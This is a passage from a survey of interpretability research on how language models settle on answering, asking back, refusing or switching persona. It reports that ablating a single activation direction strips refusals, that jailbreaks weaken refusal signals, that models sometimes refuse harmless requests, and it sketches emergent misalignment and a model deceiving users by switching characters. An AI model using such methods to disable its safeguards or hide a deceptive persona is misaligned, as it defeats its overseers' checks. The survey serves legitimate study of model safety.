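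Hanna and Ameisen found better evidence of planning over a much shorter distance, where a model uses a word it has not yet written to choose the word before it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after it is likely to be "accountant". The smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The researchers used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct what a layer's MLP computes, and found features for accountants that were active before the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed, but multiplying random features did not help.

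### Rhymes

Rhyming couplets allow a test over a longer span of text, because the first line constrains the last word of the second. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a version of the transcoder method. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

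When the researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as its end. They could also insert a word that did not rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line on that word 70% of the time, often with a sentence that led up to it naturally. In the couplet where they varied the position of the change, it worked only at the line break. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because Claude's parameters are not public.

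Results from open-weight models are more mixed. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At a single token near the end of the first line, they added 1.5 times the difference between the mean activations for first lines with two different rhymes. For most models, the second line then had the new rhyme about as often as these models rhyme correctly without steering. The words before the rhyme also changed. For example, Gemma 2 9B's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

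To check whether the model chooses the earlier words of such lines to fit the ending, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each unsteered second line, hid the first line, and had the model complete what was left. In every model, the new last word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning occurs in all these models, from 1 billion parameters up.

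Ma and Rui are more sceptical, because their interventions at the line break mostly failed. Their probes could read the coming rhyme there, and that position's advantage over the first word of the second line grew with model size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion in the Gemma 3 family. They then patched in activations from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in nearly all models above about 3 billion parameters.

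The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line. Changing that word's activation is much like editing the prompt, so the result shows only that the model uses the word at some point. Patching at the line break leaves the original word in place and changes something the model has derived from it, so a strong effect there is better evidence of a stored plan. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Altering only the rhyme information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. All these rates come from only five pairs of prompts.

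The larger Qwen3 models seem to look up the rhyme late. Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of the second line and direct attention back to the end of the first, where the model picks up the required sound. When they steered the rhyme features, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. But the words the steered models wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words did.

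The two tests differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding that the words before a rhyme prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place while the model chose its last word. With such a strong cue, a model can find a rhyme after almost any beginning, which could hide a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the cue, so their test can detect a smaller effect. Both results would make sense if the model attended to the earlier rhyme word while writing and this slightly influenced its wording. That would be a form of preparation that doesn't require a plan at the line break.

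A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in both Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma-3-27B, but patching showed that only Gemma used that information. Reading a response mode with a probe therefore doesn't establish that the model uses it. Response modes also differ from rhymes because the prompt dictates the rhyme, whereas the same request can lead one model to answer and another to ask a question.

### Answering or asking back

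Jalal-Kamali carried out the fullest test so far of whether a model settles on a response mode before it starts to write. In the first part, which compared behaviour, six models received 100 everyday requests, such as comforting a friend whose father has just died, and a second version of each that added pressure towards an unsuitable tone, such as an instruction to be "excessively cheerful and playful". All six models then labelled every reply without being told which model had written it. The final label for each reply was the one chosen most often by the five models that had not written it.

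| Model | Asked back, plain request | Complied fully, plain request | Complied fully, under pressure | Declined but offered an alternative, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 35 | 3 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 57 | 46 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 93 | 10 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 95 | 41 | 41 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2 | 96 | 26 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 100 | 66 | 23 |

The models that complied with nearly every plain request differed greatly under pressure. GPT-5 usually declined and proposed something more suitable, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually complied. Another set of 100 prompts instructed the models to leave ethics out of their advice. Claude Opus 4.7 objected openly but still helped on 17 prompts, and rejected the instruction and withheld the advice on 8. GPT-5 objected but helped on 5 and withheld the advice on 16. The other four models combined responded in either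 of these ways on only one prompt.

Llama and the other models stopped asking clarifying questions entirely under pressure. Llama's tendency to ask therefore depends heavily on how much the request leaves open, which affects how to interpret the probe's results.

Jalal-Kamali examined the activations of only one of the six models, Llama, which was a convenient subject because it asked and answered almost equally often. The probe was tested at every fourth layer, and its best balanced accuracy at the last prompt token was 0.87. This measure, which averages the accuracy on requests that led to questions and the accuracy on the rest, was 0.63 at the first layer and 0.74 at layer 20, and it stayed above 0.83 from layer 36 to layer 76. Because so many layers gave similar results, choosing the best one cannot have inflated the score much. Jalal-Kamali also repeated the whole procedure 200 times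 with shuffled labels, and from layer 16 onwards none of the shuffled runs did as well as the real one.

The lead of about 15 percentage points over the 0.72 accuracy from the 1-billion-parameter model, which had not written the replies, is probably real, but its size is not well established. With only 100 requests, each accuracy is uncertain by roughly seven to nine points.

For the steering test, Jalal-Kamali computed the direction at layer 40 from half of the requests and applied it to the other 50. Without steering, Llama asked back on 40% of them. Pushes of 3, 6 and 12 units towards asking raised the rate to 50%, 60% and 86%, and equal pushes the other way lowered it to 16%, 4% and 0%. The strongest pushes were about as large as the activation itself and could have broken the model's output, but the replies stayed fluent and on topic. Those under the strongest push towards asking were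 requests for clarification with several questions each. The smaller pushes are better evidence of how the model normally works, and they also moved the rate in the expected direction.

Only the ablation experiment had a control with random directions. Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. On one half of the requests, the number of questions fell from 21 to 9, with 14 replies changing from asking to not asking and 2 changing the other way. After the halves were swapped and the direction recomputed, the number fell from 23 to 5, with 18 replies changing from asking to not asking and none changing the other way. Ablating random directions barely changed the number of questions, even though it affected the model enough to change the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies.

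The directions from the two halves were also similar, with a cosine of 0.82 (identical directions would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0). The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a few odd requests, but it covers only one model and 100 requests of one kind. The label for asking back also included off-task replies, although most replies with that label were requests for clarification.

These interventions show that Llama uses something along this direction, but not what the direction represents. It might represent a coming question, which would make it a true mode signal, or it might represent that a request is missing information. Both would produce the same steering and ablation results. If the direction represents missing information, pushing along it would make the model treat a clear request as incomplete and ask a question, while removing it would make the model treat an incomplete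 request as clear. Only the gap between the two probes favours a mode signal, and that gap may exist because a 1-billion-parameter model is worse at detecting what a request leaves out.

Requests that a model identifies as incomplete but answers anyway could distinguish the two explanations. If the direction represents incompleteness, these requests should project as far along it as requests that lead the model to ask a clarifying question. If it represents the upcoming clarifying question, they should project about as far as ordinary requests that the model answers. Models often answer requests they identify as ambiguous, so such cases should be easy to collect.

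The experiment also leaves uncertain when Llama settles between asking and answering. The probe used activations from before the first word, but the steering acted on every token, including those of the reply as Llama wrote it. Llama might settle at the end of the prompt, or it might do so over its first few words, with the earlier signal having no effect, like the signal at the line break in most of the rhyming models. Patching could help here too. A researcher could copy the activation at the last prompt token from a request that leads to a question into one that leads to an answer, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model then asks a question.

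## Refusing a request

Researchers have probably studied refusal more than any other response mode, partly because refusals are easy to provoke and tend to open with one of a few stock phrases. The best-known result, from 2024, is that a single direction in a chat model's activations can control whether it refuses. Much of the later research is about what that direction represents, and whether a model that won't help with a crime is in the same mode as one that declines to answer because it doesn't know which sport someone plays.

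### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful instructions from four safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They averaged each model's activations over 128 instructions of each kind, at every layer and every formatting token after the user's message, and took the difference between the harmful and harmless means. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

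They then tested this direction on new requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and hardly any of 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction made the models refuse far fewer of the harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally listed them. With the direction added, it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

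If removing the direction eliminates most refusals, the models need it to refuse. If adding it makes them refuse harmless requests, it is also enough to cause refusals. A direction that merely accompanied refusals would have neither effect. Neither result shows what the direction represents.

The prompts make that hard to tell, because the two sets differ in harmfulness, in wording and in outcome. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of these adds its own vector to the activations. The difference of means is then

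d = h + w + r

where h stands for harmfulness, w for the wording typical of the harmful collections, and r for the coming refusal. Adding d could produce a refusal because r triggers one. It could also do so because h makes the request seem dangerous, and the model refuses dangerous requests. The reply about yoga, which went on to warn of strain on the body, fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Ablation can't settle the matter either, since it removes the whole mixture.

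### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Models sometimes accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, and researchers can use these mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that refusal depends partly on the formatting tokens after a request, so they recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they compared the activations for the mistakes with those for harmful requests that the models refused and harmless requests that they accepted.

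| Request | Closer at the end of the request to | Closer at the end of the prompt to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, they tended to group by whether the model refused. The tokens in between are the same for every request, so the change must come from the model's own processing.

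Each position yields a direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which judging a request harmful and producing refusal language would lead to different answers. They described what a user wanted to do, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

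When asked about a user who wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a model that was refusing would have declined to answer. The researchers conceded that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by promoting words that the model has learned to use in refusals.

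Zhao and colleagues' example of a user who wants to make a bomb is more informative, because the model's normal answer there is "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which literally means that the request could do no harm. The direction made a negative word more likely even where that word contradicted a judgment of harm. This doesn't explain the effect of the harmfulness direction, which led to refusals in ordinary conversation but to "Certainly" in the cake test.

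These models therefore appear to represent harmfulness and refusal as separate signals. Only the refusal signal represents a response mode, because the harmfulness signal concerns the prompt. The two usually occur together, but some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal training, weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Training the models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

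This makes the harmfulness signal useful for catching requests that a model wrongly accepts. On jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, a classifier using Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. However, such a classifier detects whether a request is harmful, not whether the model is about to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) proposes a training method that couples the two directions, so that a model that detects harm is more likely to refuse.

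### Where the harmfulness signal comes from

A model can represent harm without having learned to refuse. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless requests along a direction in the residual streams of 12 small models, including base models and models whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Ordinary text often discusses harmful intent, so it is unsurprising that a model trained only to continue text represents it.

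Later training seems to connect this existing knowledge to refusal. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study of a fully open model family, steered the finished chat model with harmfulness directions taken from different stages of training. Directions from late in the initial training on text had a modest effect, while those from any later stage had a much larger one.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features respond to particular dangers, mostly in ordinary text. They feed into features for harmful requests in general, which are active mainly in conversations with the assistant and promote a refusal. In one example, the model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. It would advertise either product separately,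 so it must have combined the two to recognise the danger.

Within a single pass through the layers, the model also seems to represent harmfulness before it settles whether to refuse. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946, but computation in later layers could still change whether the model refused. *SafeDepth* also copied the layer-16 activation at the last prompt token from a harmful request into the run for a harmless one. In the example shown, the model still addressed the harmless task, but the framing of its refusal changed. One example can't establish much, but research on models asking the user a question instead of answering still lacks this kind of patching test.

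### Eleven kinds of refusal

All this work concerns harmful requests, but models also decline when a request is unclear or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concerned safety, content policy or professional advice. Two concerned abilities or human characteristics that the model lacks, two concerned incomplete questions or questions with no definite answer, and one concerned harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

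Most pairs of refusal directions in Gemma had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from other prompts of the same kind, the cosine was typically at least 0.95, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and policy and the other for missing abilities or information. But each kind of refusal was measured on different prompts, so a direction for declining incomplete questions may differ from one for refusing hate speech simply because the questions are different.

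Steering along any of the directions made the models refuse more often, whether or not the prompt called for a refusal. At the strength used for the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work as a single control over whether a model refuses.

That comparison exaggerates the similarity, because the directions' effects can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, directions from the four kinds unrelated to safety made Gemma refuse 38% to 40% of harmless requests, while the other seven made it refuse 56% to 82%. The first group caught up as the strength increased. All the directions could still be acting on a single control, with some moving it further than others. The baseline is somewhat unclear, though, because the researchers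 chose test prompts so that an unsteered model would refuse half of the harmless ones, but they report that unsteered Llama refused only 26%.

The directions differed more in how they made a model refuse. For each direction, a language model classified replies to 25 harmful prompts by the main reason they gave. The table shows the most common result for four of the directions and its share of the replies.

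| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Harm, 48% | Harm, 64% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Requests for help with crime | Harm, 88% | Harm, 92% | Harm, 100% |

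Under the second of these directions, a model asked how to steal money from an old lady replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. Giving advice doesn't require a body, so the direction had replaced the obvious objection, that theft is harmful, with an irrelevant one. The effect was much weaker in Llama, where harm remained the most common reason for refusing under nine of the 11 directions.

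Ablation provides better evidence that safety refusals and other refusals don't rely on exactly the same signal. Removing the safety direction suppressed refusals based on harm, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety. Ablating a direction based on all 11 kinds of refusal affected every kind, so they also appear to share something.

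### The shared core and the long tail

To find out what refusals share, Joad and colleagues looked at sparse autoencoder features just before the reply. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, most associated with refusing in Gemma. Nearly 900 features, which they call the shared core, appeared on all 11 lists. Many others appeared on only one or a few lists and correspond to a style or subject, such as curt statements of not understanding or legal disclaimers.

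Different directions would then be different mixtures of mostly the same features, which would explain why they all raise the refusal rate. The size of the core is doubtful, however, because only a small fraction of features are active at any one token. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many that barely distinguish refusals from answers and appear on every list for that reason. The features' labels are also unreliable. One feature's label was about harmful public communications when the researchers examined all the data together, but about unsupported media formats when they examined requests beyond the model's abilities.

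Another of their comparisons casts doubt on a neat division between harmfulness and refusal. In Gemma, they computed the difference between harmless requests that the model refused and those it accepted. Since both groups are harmless, this difference should isolate refusal, or r in the formula above. Its cosine with the usual direction was only about 0.1. By this measure, the usual direction would consist mostly of harmfulness and wording, even immediately before the reply.

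Comparing refused with accepted harmful requests gives a second estimate of r. If refusal added the same vector for harmless and harmful requests, the two estimates should agree, but their cosine was only about 0.24 to 0.28. The requests that models wrongly refuse or accept may be unusual in other ways. For example, harmless requests that models refuse often sound dangerous, and harmful ones that they accept may be less plainly harmful. But the result fits poorly with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the representations of refused harmless requests lay close to those of refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. The two groups studied different models, and nobody has tested whether this explains the discrepancy.

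### Refusals that develop during the reply

A model may also begin to answer and then refuse. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to a disguised request for weapon instructions. The model wrote one sentence of an answer, then refused at the start of the next. Writing that sentence put the subject in plain words for the first time, which activated features for harmful requests. A measurement at the end of the prompt could not have detected this refusal, because the model had not yet combined the parts of the request.

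In reasoning models, the text written before the answer plays a larger role in refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it replies. Changing the activations had a limited effect on refusal when the original reasoning was kept, but a much larger effect when the model wrote new reasoning under the same intervention. The new reasoning retained part of that effect after the intervention ended.

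The refusal therefore depended on both the activations and the written reasoning. This makes sense because every later token can attend to the reasoning, so the model can recompute a removed signal from it. The study covers only one model and doesn't show which parts of the reasoning mattered.

Yang and colleagues also found that searching for stock phrases misses most refusals in this model. In 50 replies they had labelled by hand, a search for expressions such as "I'm sorry" identified only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier identified 84%. Arditi and colleagues had relied on such phrases to count refusals, though they used a separate classifier to check whether the replies were harmful.

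### Declining for lack of knowledge

A model may decline a factual question because it doesn't recognise the subject, rather than because it objects to the question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found sparse autoencoder features that respond to whether a model recognises a person, film or other named thing. Steering along these features could make a chat model decline questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing recognition signal for refusal.

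Lindsey and colleagues described how declining to answer might work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. It replied that it could find no record of him. Features associated with being unable to answer were active and received input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. The researchers infer that these "can't answer" features are active by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for a known person suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball".

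Interventions supported most of this account. Activating the known-person features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, and weakening the known-answer features for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism. The tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on.

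The account may also explain some confident errors. When asked to name a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model chose a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. Its known-person features were weakly active. Apparently, recognising the name was enough to suppress its default of declining, even though it didn't know the answer. Suppressing the known-person features eventually made it decline.

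### Confabulation and refusal in a small model

Kazei tested whether a model's activations show that it is about to confabulate, meaning give a fluent and confident answer that is wrong, instead of declining. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All the questions it declined were about events after its training data was supposed to end, and nearly every question of that type named a year. A classifier could therefore predict many refusals from the year in the question, without access to the model.

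Four text-only baselines measured how much could be predicted from the questions alone. One used the question's words, and another used simple features such as its length and the year it mentioned. The other two added the subject area, and one of these also included the category's intended difficulty. The activation probe beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points on questions about recent events, where declining and confabulating both occurred. The probe therefore did more than detect a recent year, although Kazei acknowledges that a better text classifier might narrow the gap.

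The direction may detect something quite narrow. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the direction mainly promoted versions of the word "as". When steered away from refusal, the model gave wrong answers to most of the questions it had declined, so it had not been withholding answers it knew. Steering hardly affected questions that the model had answered correctly. Even the strongest push towards refusal left about half of those answers correct, with the fact appearing after an opening that sounded like a refusal. The text after the opening therefore depends largely on whether the model knows the answer.

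Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default to Claude and attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. Qwen declined little more than a third of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, whereas Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of them. Llama's developers describe a training stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would get wrong, which could explain the difference.

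But the frequency of refusals doesn't establish which response is the default inside a model. Kazei also cites as evidence the lack of a sparse autoencoder feature for confabulation, but the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it could easily have missed one. Lindsey and colleagues had more direct evidence for Claude, because they traced which features suppressed the refusal and then changed them.

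### How many modes "refusal" covers

The text of refusals varies in more ways than the internal studies have examined. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify replies by what they do, the reason they give and their wording. A reply that announces a refusal but supplies the requested material counts as compliance. They collected 3,200 replies from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts, and the models didn't comply in 77% of them.

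Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 1% cited inability. The models differed greatly on the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. In 39% of all refusals, the model immediately provided safer help, so it was both refusing the request and explaining something else.

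None of the studies of model internals has compared refusals that give an ethical reason with refusals that cite a rule, using the same request and the same model. The two kinds of refusal could be different modes or styles that a model picks up in training. For instance, apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 and in at most 4% by early 2026. This change in wording probably doesn't amount to a new mode.

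The evidence better supports separating refusal on principle from declining for lack of knowledge or ability. In Claude, the two depend on different features before the reply starts, even though both replies often begin with "I apologize". The models that Joad and colleagues studied still gave many refusals for lack of ability after the safety direction was removed. Nobody has yet tested whether Kazei's direction for declining factual questions matches the one for refusing harmful requests in the same model, so the boundary is still uncertain. On present evidence, "refusal" covers at least two modes, which have different causes but share some mechanisms for declining. Judging a request harmful is separate from both, because a model can do so and still answer.

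## Speaking as the assistant or as another character

A language model usually refuses, explains and asks clarifying questions in the voice of a polite AI assistant. A user can change that voice by asking the model to answer as a pirate or a ghost, and sometimes it changes without anyone asking. Some researchers think the polite assistant is itself a character. If so, the model's activations might show which character is speaking.

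### The assistant as a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a simple way to turn a base model into a chatbot. A developer puts a short script before the conversation, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model continues the text plausibly, so it writes what such an assistant would reply. As the conversation grows, it can influence the replies more than the script does, and a user may unintentionally lead the model to play another character. For example, someone who writes as if in a love story may get replies in the voice of a rejected lover.

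Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has learned a part. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new word narrows the range. In their example, the model has to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Shkolnikov's guessing game, in which models spread their answers over all ten options, supports this account.

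"Role-Play with Large Language Models" concludes that a dialogue agent has no true voice underneath its characters and is "role-play all the way down". But the paper takes no position on whether a model represents its characters internally, so its theory does not predict a signal in the activations. It also focuses on base models, which developers have not yet trained to play one particular part.

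In an exchange quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers objects that a trained assistant is no longer playing a part. He says Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". The difference is roughly that between an actor playing a doctor and a real doctor. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, replied with a transcript in which the model writes John F. Kennedy's lines. It seems odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. Part of this dispute is empirical, because a model could represent the assistant in the same way it represents Kennedy, or differently.

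*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the theory to trained chat models. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The paper uses this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code begins to express harmful intentions in unrelated conversations. A person who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the assistant seem like a more malicious character. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader harm does not appear, because writing the code no longer suggests malice.

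The main objection, which Marks and colleagues discuss, is that the assistant character may not account for everything a chat model does. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. In variants of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences affected the result even though the text was the user's. The assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or training may have given the model preferences that belong to no character.

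Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could deceive users without playing a dishonest character. If developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject came up. That character would be honest when it said it didn't know. Researchers who studied only the assistant character would miss the switch, but they might detect it from a signal for which character is speaking.

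### How researchers built the Assistant Axis

If the assistant is one character among many, it should have a place among the others in activation space. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role, which are instructions that come before the conversation.
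2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each system prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. One question asked for the model's view of people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat and a cynic would answer differently.
3. Another language model judged whether each response adopted the role fully, adopted it partly while still identifying as an AI, or did not adopt it.
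4. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, keeping full and partial role-play separate. After they dropped roles with too few usable responses, each model had between 377 and 463 of these role vectors.
5. They subtracted the mean role vector and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
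6. They also recorded 1,200 responses from the default assistant. It answered the same questions under four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first component ran from fantastical or unconventional characters to professional ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering all the roles, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the professional end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

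Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly as

a = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

where d is the mean activation of the default assistant and r₁ to rₙ are the vectors for fully adopted roles. This is a difference of means, like the refusal direction. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, which puts the two directions within about 45° of each other. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models, where the first component might turn out to be something else.

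The first component was very similar across the models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 for every pair. Later components matched less well. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to theirs.

However, all three models were given the same list of roles, and principal component analysis finds whatever varies most within that list. A list of 275 ordinary occupations, with no ghosts or bards, might have produced a different first component. The strong correlation shows that the models represent these characters similarly, but not that the difference between assistants and ghosts is generally the most important one in their activations.

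### Before chat training, and under steering

Lu and colleagues tested whether chat training had created the axis by running responses from Gemma's chat model through its base model. The resulting components were nearly identical to the chat model's. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the axis predates chat training, because both models processed the same texts. Any competent language model would probably represent the difference between a bard's answer and a consultant's, whether or not it also represented an assistant.

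Steering gave better evidence. The researchers added the axis from the chat models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then had them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore affected how the base models described a speaker, even though they had not been trained as assistants. This supports Marks and colleagues' claim that the assistant draws on helpful human characters in the initial training text.

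Lu and colleagues tested the chat models on 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models usually took on the job but still identified as AIs. When steered away from the assistant end, they more often claimed to be someone else.

| Model | Roles nearest the assistant end of the first component | Roles nearest the other end | Identity claimed when steered away |
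|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Engineer, analyst, researcher | Bohemian, trickster, bard | Mostly nonhuman, then mystical |
| Qwen 3 32B | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster | Mostly human |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator | Ghost, hermit, wraith | Human or nonhuman about equally, then mystical |

Qwen, playing a debugger, normally gave its own name. After a moderate push, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. After a stronger push, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to "the god of the code".

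Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ran a related control with random directions in *Many Are My Names*, using Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. They found sparse autoencoder features that made a character mention being an AI or take on the assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help. None of 150 random directions, scaled to similar strengths, had such an effect. This suggests that disturbing a model is not enough by itself to make it fall back into the assistant's voice, though the study did not test the Assistant Axis itself.

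### Conversations that move the model

Early research on persona drift mostly concerned characters assigned by a system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds. Lu and colleagues note one explanation from the early research, which is that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation gets longer. This explanation cannot account for drift away from the default assistant when there is no system prompt.

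To study the default persona, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users. For each kind of conversation, they invented five users with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. For each turn, they averaged the activations over the reply and over all the conversations that had reached that turn, then projected the average onto the axis.

The models drifted only slightly from the assistant end when helping with coding or writing. They moved much further away in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users.

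Individual messages followed a similar pattern. Replies near the assistant end followed requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions. Replies far from it tended to follow emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its experience, and complaints that it was hiding behind its training. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved the models away from the assistant end, though writing help as a whole did not.

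### Gradual drift or a reaction to the latest message

In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes the models as drifting "steadily" away from the assistant in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The average curves slope down, but a typical conversation may not drift steadily. If each of 100 conversations dropped abruptly at a different turn, their average would still decline smoothly.

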